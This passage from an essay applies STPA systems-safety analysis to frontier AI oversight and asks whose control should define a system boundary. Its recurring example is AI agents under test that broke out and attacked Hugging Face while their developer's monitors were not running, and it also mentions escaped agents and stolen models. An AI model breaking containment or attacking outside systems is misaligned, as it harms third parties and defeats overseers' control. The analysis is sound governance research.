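De Troya and colleagues' merged map includes several levels of government, as do Leveson's own models of Moerdijk and NASA. *STPA Analysis of Frontier AI as a Sociotechnical System*, a self-published chapter, goes much further, with 14 kinds of controller, from a "global polity" at the top through states and investors to laboratories, chip makers and labour ministries. It lists six bodies for the United States alone, including Congress and the office that issues export controls. Workers, consumers and citizens are at the bottom, as the process that the others control.

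The chapter justifies the long list by arguing that failures happen in the connections between actors, and that an analyst can't see a connection if one of the actors is left out. This is a reason to include actors whether or not any one designer can influence them. This reasoning also brings in some doubtful controllers. The "global polity" gives legitimacy to the other actors but doesn't supervise anyone, so it would fail Leveson and Thomas's narrower test of control. The list is also incomplete, because it omits courts and campaign groups even though lawsuits appear among the control actions.

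A self-published analysis is weak evidence about how AI oversight works, but this one is a useful example of how the boundary affects the findings. Both the chapter and Carlucci and colleagues examined laboratories' published safety frameworks. Carlucci and colleagues looked inside the company and found that nobody has the stated job of pausing a model. The chapter argues that laboratories bind only themselves and can amend their frameworks whenever they choose. Both criticisms could be correct, but a company can fix the first by giving someone that job, while the second requires an outside body with the power to enforce the commitments.

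The wider model can also include problems that the narrower one cannot represent. For example, according to the chapter, competition authorities mainly review mergers, while long contracts for computing capacity are concentrating power in the AI industry.

Kroll and colleagues would instead include as much of a system's development, operation and management as an analyst needs to trace how the losses could happen, whoever controls it. For the break-in, this principle would immediately include Hugging Face's security, since the agents could not have got in without a weakness there. Leveson's rule, applied from OpenAI's position, left it out. But Kroll and colleagues deliberately leave the detailed model unspecified, so it is hard to know where they would draw the boundary.

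| Work | Implied designer | What is left outside | Reason given for the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Troya and colleagues | None named; the city commissioned the tool | No line drawn; the map runs from the caseworker to parliament | None, though they explain their choice of participants |
| Carlucci and colleagues | The developer's staff and executives | Government and the rest of society | Mixing the levels would make the analysis too diffuse |
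| Barrett and colleagues | Whoever operates a system that contains AI | Management, regulators, other AI systems, the development stage | To begin with a simple case |
| *From Silos to Systems* | Developers and users, and an algorithm in the insulin case | Regulators and most other governance | Where people said they had control, and what information was available |
| *STPA Analysis of Frontier AI as a Sociotechnical System* | None; its remedies are for many institutions | Very little, though courts and campaign groups are missing | Failures happen in the connections between actors |
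| Kroll and colleagues | None | Anything not needed to trace a loss | The analysis has to cover the paths to the losses |

Only Carlucci and colleagues and *From Silos to Systems* connect the boundary to control, and each also gives another reason for where it lies. Most of these researchers were not trying to follow Leveson's rule, so the variety in the table doesn't show that the rule gives inconsistent results.

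### Would two teams agree?

Carlucci and colleagues write that different analysts working from the same sources would plausibly produce different control structures and identify different hazards, and they present their own model as one defensible version. They consider such variation normal for qualitative safety methods, which they think can make an analyst's judgements open to checking but can't remove the need for judgement. Their expectation is reasonable, but they did not test it.

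*From Silos to Systems* recommends that several analysts, preferably with different backgrounds, do the same analysis and compare their lists of hazards. In its own three cases, the lead author did each analysis and the co-authors reviewed it. Review can catch mistakes, but reviewers who start from a finished diagram may find it harder to imagine a different one.

None of the six works in the table compares independent analyses of the same system. The works also aren't fully independent of each other, since Fillingham worked on two of them and Roel Dobbe helped write both the Dutch study and *From Silos to Systems*. They differ in too many other ways as well. For example, one concerns a company's coding agent and another the world economy, so their boundaries might differ even if the analysts agreed completely about how to draw them.

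A better test would give several teams the same documents about one accident and the same list of losses. The Hugging Face break-in would suit this, because OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR have all published accounts of it. Some teams would all take OpenAI as the designer and use the same threshold for "some control". If their boundaries still differed, the cause would probably be how they read the evidence. Other teams would each take a different actor as the designer, and any additional disagreement among them would suggest that the choice of designer matters. A last group would work without the rule, to show whether the rule reduces disagreement between analysts.

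The distinction matters in practice because more openness can settle only some disagreements. One civil society participant in the Dutch study couldn't tell whether Avola's incident reports were technical error logs or notes on individual residents' cases. The city could answer that by publishing an example. But the ombudsman's staff objected that the map left out the human side of the system, and they would probably say the same about a map drawn from complete information.

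## Whose control should count when there is no single designer?

An analyst who knew exactly what everyone could do would still have to decide whose control should define the system boundary. Systems analysts faced this problem long before anyone applied STAMP to AI. *Formulating Problems for Systems Analysis* (Checkland, 1981) describes a workbook that analysts had used in about twenty studies. The workbook's hardest question, whose answer also affected the results most, was who had posed the problem and who could make the decisions.

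Frontier AI has at least five candidates: the body that commissioned the analysis, the highest authority in the hierarchy, an imagined planner who could redesign everything, all the actors together, and each actor for itself. But Leveson's rule may not apply to an arrangement that nobody designed.

### Does the rule cover systems that nobody designed?

Leveson and Thomas come closest to addressing this question in the handbook appendix, where they prefer systems theory for designed systems and complexity theory for undesigned ones. In a designed system, they write, people know the basic design and control changes to it. An undesigned system's behaviour is so hard to predict that researchers have to study it as it arises. AI oversight as a whole meets neither condition for a designed system, though a single statute within it can meet both.

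Still, the passage doesn't limit where the boundary rule applies. Leveson and Thomas are choosing a theory in it, and they don't mention boundaries. They say only that systems theory "appears to be most appropriate" for designed systems, partly because it is easier to use. In the same appendix, they write that the engineering concept of control also applies to social and organisational systems, and they don't offer a different boundary rule for systems without a designer. The passage is better read as a warning about prediction. An analyst can list what the European Commission controls today, but will probably have to revise the list more often than the designer of a valve would.

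Leveson and Thomas also reject the idea, central to Maier's work, that a system of systems needs special treatment. They argue that the same methods work at every level because any system can be part of a larger one. That may be true of tracing feedback or finding unsafe control actions, but it doesn't help draw the system boundary, because the analyst still has to name a designer before applying the controllability rule.

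According to the appendix, a system must have a purpose, which the people analysing it have to state and agree on. In its airport example, the airlines' version of the system includes check-in counters, ramps and taxiways, while the shopkeepers' version includes shops and customers. The parties to AI oversight share no overall purpose, but analysts can state a limited one, such as keeping AI agents under test out of other people's computers.

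### From the designer to the decision maker

The controllability rule is older than STAMP. Checkland credits it to C. West Churchman, an American philosopher who helped found operations research. Churchman drew the system boundary around whatever the *decision maker* controls and treated the rest as environment.

Churchman's wording in *The Systems Approach* (1968) is looser than Checkland's summary. In the passage reproduced on Wikiquote's *C. West Churchman* page, something lies outside a system if the system "can do relatively little about" it, and the environment is the things and people that are "fixed" or "given" from the system's point of view. "Relatively little" still allows some influence, so Churchman's wording leaves the same uncertainty as Leveson's "some control".

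The definition of a system's environment has to include relevance as well as lack of control, or the environment of a chemical plant would include distant stars. Leveson and Thomas count only things that can affect the system's state. Checkland cites Optner's definition of the environment as everything that might conceivably bear on the system's operation, and calls it frightening for the analyst, who could never finish the list. An analyst therefore needs to ask whether each condition matters to the purpose and whether the decision maker can do much about it.

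Churchman's version suits AI oversight better in one respect. It refers to a decision maker, who may be running a system that nobody designed, whereas Leveson's refers to a designer, who shapes a system, usually before it runs. AI oversight has many decision makers, so the analyst has too many candidates rather than none.

A system's designers, decision makers and clients are also often different people. Richardson and Courtney's *A Churchmanian theory of knowledge management system design* includes the aim of unifying these three groups among its design principles, which would be unnecessary if they were usually the same people.

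The table applies the five candidates to the purpose of keeping agents under test out of other people's computers.

| Whose control counts | Example | Inside the model | Left outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| The body that commissioned the analysis | OpenAI | Its test environments, monitoring and staff | Regulators, rivals, the platforms its agents might attack |
| The highest authority | The US Congress | Federal agencies' powers, companies' legal duties, rules on damages | Other governments, and laboratories with no business in the United States |
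| An imagined planner | Nobody | Everything that human decisions could change | Physical limits |
| All actors together | Laboratories, regulators, courts, platforms and campaigners | Whatever at least one of them controls | Whatever none of them controls alone |
| Each actor for itself | The same bodies, with a model each | In each model, what that actor controls | In each model, everyone else |

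### The client and the highest authority

The client's control is the easiest to count, because the client has asked for recommendations and is waiting to use them. If OpenAI commissions an analysis of its test environments and the analysts recommend removing a flawed program, OpenAI can remove it within days.

But the client may not be the one who decides. Checkland describes a holding company that commissioned a study of a new product, although the managers of one of its companies made the decisions. The managers' aims for the product covered a year or two, while the larger aim of reshaping the business would take five to ten. In AI, a charity might pay for a study of safety at AI laboratories. If the analysts drew the boundary around what the charity controls, their model would cover grants and publications but include little about the laboratories. The analysts should ask whose decisions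 the charity wants to improve.

Midgley and Rajagopalan, in *Critical Systems Thinking, Systemic Intervention and Beyond*, report an old criticism that systems analysts tend to support only the views of the clients who pay them, unless they have strong ethics and some skill at bringing other people in. The controllability rule could make this bias harder to see, because an analyst can leave out what a client would rather not discuss and truthfully say that the client doesn't control it.

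An analyst who starts from Leveson's generic control structure, which has a legislature at the top, would naturally choose the highest authority. Congress could create a regulator, let it block releases, change who pays for damage, or override state laws. An analysis done for Congress could find gaps between agencies that no agency would regard as its own problem. It could also produce requirements for Congress to pass down, as a government can for a chemical plant.

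It is less clear how far down Congress's control reaches. Leveson and Thomas say that each body in a control structure has control and authority over those *immediately* below it. Congress can affect a laboratory's test environment only through an agency, the company's managers and its engineers, and any of them may weaken the effect.

The 0-to-3 scale from the Hugging Face example can roughly represent this if we assume that control through a chain is no stronger than its weakest link. Suppose Congress set up the federal centre that OpenAI proposed, which would evaluate models but could not block them. Congress would directly control the centre's duties, scored 3, but the centre could only try to persuade a laboratory not to release a model, scored 1. Congress's control over the release through this chain would therefore be 1. If Congress gave the centre the power to block releases, both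 links would score 3, and so would the chain.

The size of Congress's system therefore depends on whether the analyst counts the chains of control that exist or those Congress could build. Many of a laboratory's decisions fall outside the system if the analyst counts existing chains, but counting possible ones brings in almost the whole American industry, including details that Congress would learn about only from a hearing months later. An analyst drafting a bill needs to count the possible chains, while one planning for next month's tests should use the existing ones.

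The larger difficulty is that no legislature is the highest authority for frontier AI. A model with Congress at the top could describe American oversight well, but China's laboratories and the European Commission would be outside the system boundary, in the environment.

### The imagined planner

Some policy writers address a planner who could rearrange everything, the "we" that Chesterman objects to. In a model built for this planner, almost nothing belongs to the environment, because people could in principle change any law, contract or company.

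Checkland recommends plotting boundaries by control and comparing them with people's official responsibilities, since many problems in organisations come from a mismatch between the two. A post titled "coordinator" is quite often a sign of such a mismatch. An analyst can extend this method by listing the conditions that would prevent a loss and then looking for somebody who controls each one. If nobody controls a condition, the analyst has found a missing controller, which a model that starts from existing bodies might never show.

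The planner is a much worse source of recommendations. Suppose the analysis recommends that one inspectorate approve every dangerous test at every laboratory in the world. This might prevent accidents, but no one can carry it out. OpenAI could admit inspectors to its own tests. The European Commission could perhaps require inspections of companies that sell in the EU, if the courts read the AI Act broadly. Only the Chinese government could require inspections of a laboratory that works and sells solely in China. These three recommendations face different obstacles, and an analyst who writes for the planner has no reason to separate them.

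Churchman, as quoted on Wikiquote, calls it "sheer nonsense" to expect any human being to identify society's central problems and determine how to solve them. Churchman adds that the larger a system becomes, the harder it is to say what its legitimate values are. An imagined planner needs values too, such as a view on how much delay in medical research is acceptable for a given amount of protection from a dangerous model. The analyst may choose those values without noticing.

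Experience with real planners is also discouraging. Midgley and Rajagopalan describe how early systems analysts often acted as experts and did not properly involve the people who would have to carry out their advice. Those people often found the advice unacceptable and ignored or resisted it. Checkland met a group of government advisers in Western Europe who complained that ministers always decided for political reasons, whatever the analysis showed. Checkland thought the advisers were wrong to leave out the political consequences of each option, which were part of the problem because their clients were politicians. The same omission is very easy to make with an imagined planner, who has no voters, allies or budget.

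### All actors together, or each for itself

Combining the real actors' control avoids some of these difficulties. In the notation used for the break-in, the combined system is the union of the separate ones:

*U*(*t*) = *S*(1, *t*) ∪ *S*(2, *t*) ∪ … ∪ *S*(*n*, *t*)

With four actors and the middle threshold, the union contained seven of the eight conditions, all except the pace of rivals. At least one real body can do something about each condition in the union, so the union is a good way to check whether separate models have missed anything.

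It is a poor description of a controller, though. An analyst who treated Hugging Face and OpenAI as one designer would conclude that this designer had both the information and the power to stop the break-in, when for days only Hugging Face had the information and only OpenAI had the power.

The union can also be too small, because it leaves out what the actors could do only by cooperating. No single laboratory can slow the whole industry, but all of them together could if they made an agreement and kept it. Let *J*(*t*) be the set of conditions that the actors could control at threshold *t* by acting together. If no actor loses a power by cooperating, *J*(*t*) contains everything in *U*(*t*) and possibly more. Any conditions in *J*(*t*) but not in *U*(*t*) are things for the actors to negotiate about.

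Whether the analyst should draw the boundary around *U* or *J* depends on whether an agreement would hold. The Californian water users Elinor Ostrom studied shared courts that could enforce an agreement. Laboratories in different countries mostly lack such courts, so the smaller set is the safer description of what anyone controls today.

An analyst also has to decide who belongs to "all actors". A thief who steals a model controls what the copy does. If the thief counts as one of the actors, the thief's choices move inside the system, and nobody has to plan for them as part of the worst-case environment. Leveson and Thomas's definition of a system would exclude the thief, because it requires the parts to act together towards a common goal and the thief doesn't share the goal of preventing the loss. A laboratory shares that goal only in part, since it also wants to release its models before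 its rivals do. Laboratories probably have to count as members anyway, because a model of AI oversight would have very few controllers without them.

The remaining option is to count each actor's own control, with a separate model for OpenAI, the Commission, Hugging Face and so on. This best fits Leveson's reason for the rule, which was to give designers tasks they can carry out. Every recommendation has somebody to act on it, and each actor can correct mistakes about its own powers.

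Separate models can each be good and still lead to a bad result together. Ackoff, who wrote about organisations as systems, observed that in an imperfectly organised system every part may do as well as possible by its own objectives while the whole falls short of its objectives. STPA's assumption of a worst-case environment makes this more likely. If Anthropic does its own analysis, OpenAI is part of the environment, so Anthropic's analysts should assume that OpenAI will not slow down. They will then probably advise Anthropic against slowing down alone, and OpenAI's analysts will reason the same way about Anthropic. Neither team will recommend that the two companies slow down together, even though no one has made an error.

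Separate models are still probably the best of the five bases for recommendations, because an actor can at least use its own model. The imagined planner is the worst, and is more useful for finding things that every separate model has left out, such as an agreement between rivals.

### Control as it is and as it ought to be

None of the five candidates settles who *should* have control. Werner Ulrich, a Swiss social scientist and philosopher, developed Churchman's ideas into twelve questions about where people draw boundaries and whom those boundaries serve. He calls this practice *boundary critique*. In *Critical Systems Heuristics*, Ulrich and Reynolds (2020) explain that people answer each question twice, once for what is the case and once for what ought to be.

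Three of the questions are about control. The table applies them to the European Commission's supervision of AI testing, where success means that no test harms outsiders. The last column shows one possible view, and a laboratory would dispute parts of it.

| Question | What is | What ought to be |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the conditions of success? | Mostly the laboratories, which design and run the tests | The Commission, for minimum standards, within limits that elected legislators choose |
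| Which conditions does the system control? | Fines and access to the EU market; its power over testing before release is in dispute | Also the containment of dangerous tests, with enough specialists to check it |
| Which conditions lie outside the decision maker's control? | Court rulings, the security of attacked platforms, laboratories that don't sell in the EU | Court rulings, what outside evaluators publish, what campaigners say |

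Ulrich's *A Brief Introduction to Critical Systems Heuristics (CSH)* offers a more exact test of who is in control, defining the decision maker as whoever can change the measure of success. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of OpenAI's own standards, which the company could have changed. By this test, the laboratories are the decision makers for most testing before release, even if the Commission can fine them.

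Leveson's rule does not address what ought to lie *outside* control. An engineer usually has no reason to leave a controllable valve in the environment, but a regulator may have reason to leave some things outside its control. The Commission's work might be easier if it could decide what evaluators and campaigners publish, but then they could not expose its mistakes. Ulrich suggests deciding what should stay outside control from the viewpoint of people who are not involved in the decision, and they have the most to lose if nobody can check the decision maker.

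Leveson's rule uses only the middle column of the table. The last column differs from it mainly on the containment of tests and the specialists to check that containment, and these differences are proposals for reform. Ulrich expects such differences in most cases. An analyst who keeps the columns separate can describe the Commission's present powers accurately and still argue that they are too weak.

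Ulrich's questions don't produce a correct boundary, and Ulrich says no method could. The choice is a "question of legitimacy rather than of validity", which democratic institutions have to settle once everyone can see what each boundary leaves out. This works fairly well inside the EU, where legislators can decide what the Commission ought to control, but no democratic body has authority over both the Commission and the US Commerce Department. Ulrich's approach therefore has the same gap as Leveson's, since there is a legitimate place to argue about each part of AI oversight but nowhere to argue about the whole.

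The questions are also not easy to use. In a comment on Ulrich's *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics*, a reader who had studied them for a master's degree said that the people interviewed liked the idea but that the wording was inaccessible. Ulrich replied that most people manage with the short versions once they understand what each question is for.

### Does the rule protect the status quo?

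People often gain and lose control. If an analyst draws the boundary around what an actor controls now, everything the actor can't yet change becomes something to adapt to. Midgley and Rajagopalan report that John Mingers and Michael Jackson made this objection in the early 1980s to systems methods that brought managers and workers together. They argued that these projects usually focused so locally that unjust political and economic relationships became part of the environment, and the participants adapted to them.

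The objection applies at least as well to the controllability rule. A campaign group that followed the rule would treat a laboratory's secrecy as given and look for ways around it, and might never consider campaigning for a disclosure law.

Checkland partly answers this by advising analysts to treat as given only what lies outside decision makers' current *or likely future* powers. They should also write down each constraint they accept, so that they can lift it later and see what changes. The Commission's analysts could record the assumption that the AI Act doesn't cover testing before release, then repeat the analysis without it to learn in advance what a court victory would let the Commission do.

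An analyst can also move to a larger system at any time. Belshaw, in *TB871*, quotes Churchman's example of an architect who first sees a house as a set of rooms, then asks whether the house is part of a system that includes the family. For the campaign group, the larger system would include the legislature that could pass a disclosure law.

These replies show that the rule allows a wider or later boundary, but they give nobody a reason to draw one. A company that is comfortable with its present powers can keep repeating the same analysis, so the pressure to redraw the boundary will usually have to come from someone else.

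An actor can also limit its own control on purpose, which shrinks its system and reduces the number of hazards it has to list. This makes the objection stronger. A laboratory could publish a model's weights and then treat other people's use of the model as part of the environment rather than the system. An agency could decline the authority to approve releases and so avoid responsibility for a bad one.

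STPA handles the laboratory's case fairly well. Publishing the weights is a control action, so the analysts have to ask when it would lead to a hazard, as they would for switching off a boiler. They need to ask this before publication, while the weights are still inside the system boundary. After an accident, an investigator can ask the same question by drawing the boundary as it stood on the day the laboratory decided to publish.

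Refusing a power is harder to catch. Failing to act is one of the four ways a control action can be unsafe, but analysts will examine the refusal only if they have listed "accept the power" as a control action. It would help to add to Leveson's rule that any power an actor could take up by its own decision counts as one it already has. The agency could then no longer shrink its system by refusing a power. This addition seems reasonable for an agency or company that has been offered a specific power, but it works badly for Congress, which could take up so many powers that its system would again include nearly the whole industry.

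### People who are affected but control nothing

Suppose an escaped AI agent attacks a platform that holds someone's private files. The owner of the files can't influence the laboratory's tests, the platform's security or the law. The system defined by their control is therefore empty at every threshold, and they add nothing to the union of everyone's control. The controllability rule gives the analyst no reason to include them.

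This happens outside AI too. Ulrich and Reynolds worked on a project with the Makushi, an indigenous people in Guyana. The government and international companies wanted more of the region's timber, gold and fish, and many of the resulting projects affected the Makushi without involving them.

The main reply is that STPA starts with losses, and a stakeholder can name a loss without controlling anything. The owner of the files can ask analysts to list "strangers read my private data" as a loss. Since analysts trace every hazard and unsafe control action back to a loss, this request can affect the whole analysis.

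It helps only if someone asks the owner or listens to them. Carlucci and colleagues, for example, listed only the developer's own losses. Ulrich addresses this more directly in his questions, one of which is about who acts as *witness* for people who are affected but not involved, including those who can't speak for themselves, such as future generations. STPA has no such role, but an analyst could easily add one. The ombudsman's staff in the Dutch welfare study came close to filling it.

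Ulrich also argues that affected people can challenge a boundary without expertise. Suppose officials plan to introduce a new farming method in the Makushi region. A resident can challenge the plan without predicting its effects, by asking who will have the means and skills to use the method and whether the plan will serve only them. In the same way, the owner of the files could ask a laboratory why its list of losses includes the company's reputation but not other people's privacy. The analysts would then have to defend their boundary or change it.

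For Ulrich, experts and ordinary people meet as equals when they discuss boundaries. They have the same right to ask questions, but their knowledge is less equal. Nobody outside OpenAI could have asked why it had ignored the warnings in May and June, because nobody outside knew about them. Planners can also refuse to answer. Midgley and Rajagopalan explain that, in Ulrich's view, the people shut out may then argue polemically to embarrass the planners into a discussion. This is persuasion, and its success depends on how much the planners mind being embarrassed.

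Affected people can also enter the model as a source of feedback. They may be the first to notice that something has gone wrong, and an analyst can draw their complaints as an arrow to whoever receives them. The analyst then has to check whether the recipient can stop a test or correct a decision. If not, including affected people in the diagram doesn't make them safer.

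## How can models drawn by different actors be used together?

If OpenAI, the European Commission and Hugging Face each model only what they control, each gets a model it can act on. But no organisation can tell from its own model whether the other two are doing what it relies on them to do. Engineers have a standard way to coordinate such models inside one organisation, but it depends on someone being in charge.

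### When someone is in charge

Leveson's method works from the top down. Analysts turn the whole system's hazards into constraints, then divide those constraints among the system's components. The designers of each component treat their share as requirements.

The management structure that NASA created after the loss of Columbia shows how this works with people instead of parts. The analysts began with one hazard, which was poor engineering and management decisions that lead to a loss. They wrote four broad requirements, refined each one, and gave every office its own responsibilities. The chief engineer approved technical standards and any exceptions to them. NASA's administrator appointed and funded the chief engineer, and settled disputes between the chief engineer and the heads of the mission programmes.

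Most of this needs agreement more than authority. Leveson writes that no set of hazards is right or wrong, and that the important thing is for the stakeholders to agree on one. Turning a hazard into a constraint is mostly rewording. Allocating responsibilities is the step that needs someone in charge, because Leveson requires each responsibility to come with the authority to carry it out and accountability for doing so. She also wants someone at a higher level to resolve conflicts between components' constraints.

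NASA's administrator could do these things for NASA, and OpenAI's managers can do them for OpenAI's test environments, but nobody can do them for OpenAI, the Commission and Hugging Face together.

### What goes wrong between controllers

Leveson takes a distinction from Jacques Leplat, who studied industrial accidents. Two controllers have a *boundary area* where the separate processes they control meet, and an *overlap area* where they both influence the same process.

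In a boundary area, each side may leave a job to the other. At one iron and steel works, accidents were frequent where the blast furnace and transport departments met. A signal showing transport workers the state of the furnace had stopped working, and each department was waiting for the other to fix it. The US military lost a Milstar satellite in a similar way. The launch rocket's software used wrong figures from a data tape, and nobody had tested it with that tape because each group assumed that another group had.

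In an overlap area, both sides may act and interfere with each other. In July 2002, two aircraft were on course to collide over Überlingen in southern Germany. TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system, and the air traffic controller gave the pilots conflicting instructions. One crew followed TCAS, the other followed the controller, and the aircraft collided. They would have missed each other if both crews had followed the same source.

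One requirement for TCAS was that its advice should depart as little as possible from the ground controller's clearances. This limits how far the two can disagree, but a pilot still needs a rule for which to obey when they do. Leveson suggests that such a rule would have to come from the level above.

A military accident on 15 April 1994 had both problems. Two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The weather was clear, and an Air Force radar plane was monitoring the area. Both services were part of the same operation, which protected Kurdish refugees and enforced a no-fly zone against Iraqi aircraft.

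An Army centre ran the helicopters and an Air Force command ran the fighters. On paper, the Air Force command also had tactical control of the helicopters inside the zone, but its staff didn't see them as part of their air operations. The two control structures met only at the general in charge of the whole task force, far above the people who scheduled and tracked flights. Below that level, the services had several mistaken ideas about each other:

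- The fighters had to search the zone before other aircraft entered it. The Army helicopters had an exemption, and nobody had told the fighter pilots.
- The helicopter pilots reported their route in code names and believed that the radar plane was tracking them. The controller who took the report did not know which towns the names stood for.
- The radar plane's surveillance officer thought she was responsible only for aircraft south of the zone. The controller for the zone thought she was also tracking aircraft inside it.
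- Every evening the Army sent out a list of the next day's helicopter flights. It arrived too late for the Air Force's daily flight order, and no procedure existed for passing it on to the Air Force command.

After the accident, the military gave the helicopters compatible radios and made the radar plane broadcast their positions. It could order these changes because both services had a common commander, but having one hadn't prevented the accident. Leveson cites a suggestion that communication gets harder and risk increases with each level of management between workers and their common manager. OpenAI and the European Commission have no common manager.

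### A procedure without a common superior

Many of the mistaken ideas in Iraq were about someone else's job, and the people who held them had no routine way to check. Actors who draw separate models could therefore exchange their assumptions as well as their diagrams. A procedure for doing so might have six steps:

1. The actors agree on the losses they want to prevent and list the conditions that matter to those losses.
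2. Each actor marks how much control it has over each condition.
3. For every condition it leaves outside its system, each actor records what it assumes about that condition and who it believes is responsible.
4. The actors compare their records. Anyone named as responsible confirms or corrects what the others have assumed.
5. Where two or more actors control the same condition, they agree on a rule for who does what.
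6. They publish every condition that nobody claims.

The first step comes from STPA, although STPA doesn't require rival organisations to draw up the list together. The second applies Leveson's boundary rule once for each actor. The fifth extends her remedy for Überlingen by replacing the order from a higher authority with an agreement. The third step has a partial precedent in Checkland's advice to write down the constraints an analyst accepts, but naming who is responsible is a new proposal. The confirmation in step four and the publication in step six are also new proposals.

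The comparison in step four is easier to follow in the notation from the Hugging Face example. *S*(*i*, *t*) is actor *i*'s system at threshold *t*, so the actors who claim condition *r* are

*K*(*r*, *t*) = { *i* : *r* in *S*(*i*, *t*) }

The condition is a gap if *K* is empty and an overlap if *K* has two or more members. *Misplaced reliance* occurs when one actor names another as responsible but the second actor is not in *K*, and it appears only in the records from step three. It can be worse than an open gap because the first actor has stopped worrying about the condition. The surveillance officer and the controller over Iraq are an example.

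The records also go out of date. In 1991 the task force's mission changed, and an officer who was essential to communication between the Army and the Air Force left and was not replaced. The task force had orders to update its operations plan, but investigators in 1994 found no evidence that it did. Each record should therefore include what would make the assumption false and who would know first.

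### The procedure applied to the Hugging Face break-in

With the scores from the earlier example, four actors and the middle threshold (*t* = 2), five of the eight conditions are overlaps, two have a single owner, and one is a gap.

| Condition | Who claims it | What the actors would do next |
|---|---|---|
| Test isolation | OpenAI, Commission | Agree who can have a test stopped |
| Monitoring during tests | OpenAI, Commission | Agree who receives serious alerts, and how soon |
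| Outside evaluators' access | OpenAI, Commission | Agree whose terms apply if they differ |
| Penalties | Commission, Hugging Face | Agree how a victim's evidence reaches the authorities |
| Public disclosure | All four | Agree who warns whom, and in what order |
| Legal reach over pre-release testing | Commission | Check what the others assume about it |
| The attacked platform's own security | Hugging Face | Check what the others assume about it |
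| Rivals' pace | Nobody | Publish it as a gap |

The four actors would also write 18 records about conditions outside their own systems: four by OpenAI, two by the Commission, seven by the campaign group and five by Hugging Face. Suppose Hugging Face had written in June 2026 that laboratories contain their own tests and monitor them for misbehaviour. It would have named the right party, since OpenAI directly controlled both the containment and the monitoring. But the assumption about monitoring would have been false, because OpenAI was not running its monitors on these tests. The scores don't show whether an actor who could act is doing so, so the procedure depends on OpenAI answering the record honestly.

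The legal dispute over testing could make an accurate record outdated. Hugging Face might also write that the Commission checks whether laboratories contain their tests. If a court then decided that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests, the Commission could only try to persuade laboratories to isolate them. The number of overlaps would drop from five to one, leaving only disclosure, and Hugging Face would be relying on a check that no longer existed.

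The rules for overlaps need to be specific. For isolation, OpenAI could promise to pause a test when the Commission asks and dispute the request afterwards. This would let the Commission act faster than its current legal procedure allows. Disclosure is more difficult because the actors want different things. Hugging Face may want to warn its users immediately, while OpenAI may want to keep a software flaw secret until the software's maker has fixed it. They could agree to warn affected people at once and withhold the technical details until a fixed date. They could put this rule in a contract, which a court could enforce. OpenAI's promise to the Commission might be harder to enforce unless it became part of a legal commitment.

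Publishing a gap doesn't make anyone responsible for it, but it could still help with the pace of rivals. This is particularly true if Anthropic joined, because its record and OpenAI's would together show that each company is partly waiting for the other to slow down. Publishing that nobody is securing a particular server, however, would help attackers, so the actors should fix such a gap first or describe it only in general terms.

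Honest records will be hard to get. California is suing OpenAI over the break-in, and a statement that OpenAI had direct control over isolation could become evidence in court. Leveson met the same problem in the helicopter case, where the pilots faced possible charges of negligent homicide and their accounts changed significantly over time. Laboratories will probably be more candid about future tests than about past ones. If an actor refuses to take part, someone else can fill in its row from public statements, as long as the row is clearly labelled as a guess.

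### How much of this has anyone tried?

Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure, but researchers have tried several parts of it. The closest in scale is *Aligning Stakeholders and Actors* (Björnsdóttir and colleagues, 2023), an Icelandic study of a planned plant to burn waste for energy. The researchers used the laws and regulations on waste, building, health and local government to list everyone with a role in the project. They then drafted a control structure and asked people in different fields to check it. The final list has 26 stakeholders, including the municipalities, parliament, banks, contractors, the European Union and the public. Fifty-three people contributed a total of 455 hours over 81 meetings.

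Starting from the law is a good way to find out who should control what, and it could supply a first draft of step two for AI oversight. In the interviews, many participants raised a difficulty that the law couldn't show. They thought the hardest and riskiest part would be getting the municipalities to commit, since politicians make the decisions even though the plant is a technical project. But the participants corrected one model that the researchers had drawn, rather than drawing their own models and joining them. They were also discussing a single plant, which would have an owner.

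Several theses from MIT, where Leveson works, address how to compare controllers. *Application of STPA to the integration of multiple control systems*, from 2014, comes closest to joining finished models. Its method takes the unsafe control actions already found with STPA for each system and checks for conflicts between them. In a test on a car with three driver-assistance systems, the method found conflicts that would have kept the systems from working together on the road. A carmaker can redesign all three systems, but actors in AI oversight can mostly redesign only their own.

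*Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination* (Johnson, 2017) adds steps to STPA for analysing coordination between decision makers who depend on each other. Analysts using the extended method, STPA-Coordination, look for four kinds of flawed coordination and check nine elements of coordination, including authority, predictability and common understanding. Johnson applied it to flying unmanned aircraft alongside other military and civil traffic, and applied a version for accident investigation to a 2003 case in which a Patriot missile hit friendly forces. Both analyses identified problems or remedies that the official analyses had not. The results are promising but not conclusive, because Johnson was assessing his own method.

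Pennington, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML*, stress that coordination is different from communication. This matters for step four because two organisations can exchange records every month and still not agree on who acts first. They also report that it took 54 hours to build a computer model of an STPA-Coordination analysis for a drone that flies alongside a crewed aircraft. AI oversight has many more parties, so modelling it would probably take longer.

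In a more recent trial, described in *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026) used STPA-Coordination on a Norwegian course for drone operators. The operators managed up to three drones and swapped between two roles. They sometimes couldn't tell whether a message was a command or a suggestion from a colleague, especially during a swap, and this delayed some tasks. The same confusion could arise when a government asks a laboratory to limit a release without saying whether it would use its legal powers. A record under step three should therefore show which messages are binding.

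*System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (Kopeikin, 2024) presents a method for finding gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. The method examines combinations of control actions by several controllers, since two actions can be safe separately but unsafe together. The number of combinations grows quickly, so an algorithm first groups them into broader categories. In a case study of a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft, the method found causes of accidents that an earlier analysis of the same system had missed. Its underlying framework, set out in *Defining collaborative control interactions using systems theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023), draws on how human teams help each other. It may therefore fit less well when a regulator is investigating a laboratory, since the two hardly work as a team.

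Maier, writing on systems of systems, argues that nobody can design the whole when its parts are independent and don't share a manager, so the architect should concentrate on the interfaces between them. On the Internet, for example, members agree on how to exchange data but run their own networks as they like.

One interface missing in the Hugging Face case was a shared contact point through which an attacked platform could ask every laboratory to check its running tests. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until four days after Hugging Face announced it, and a contact point might have saved several of those days. It would not have prevented the break-in, but setting it up would require far less agreement than creating a common regulator.

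### Is overlap a danger or a backup?

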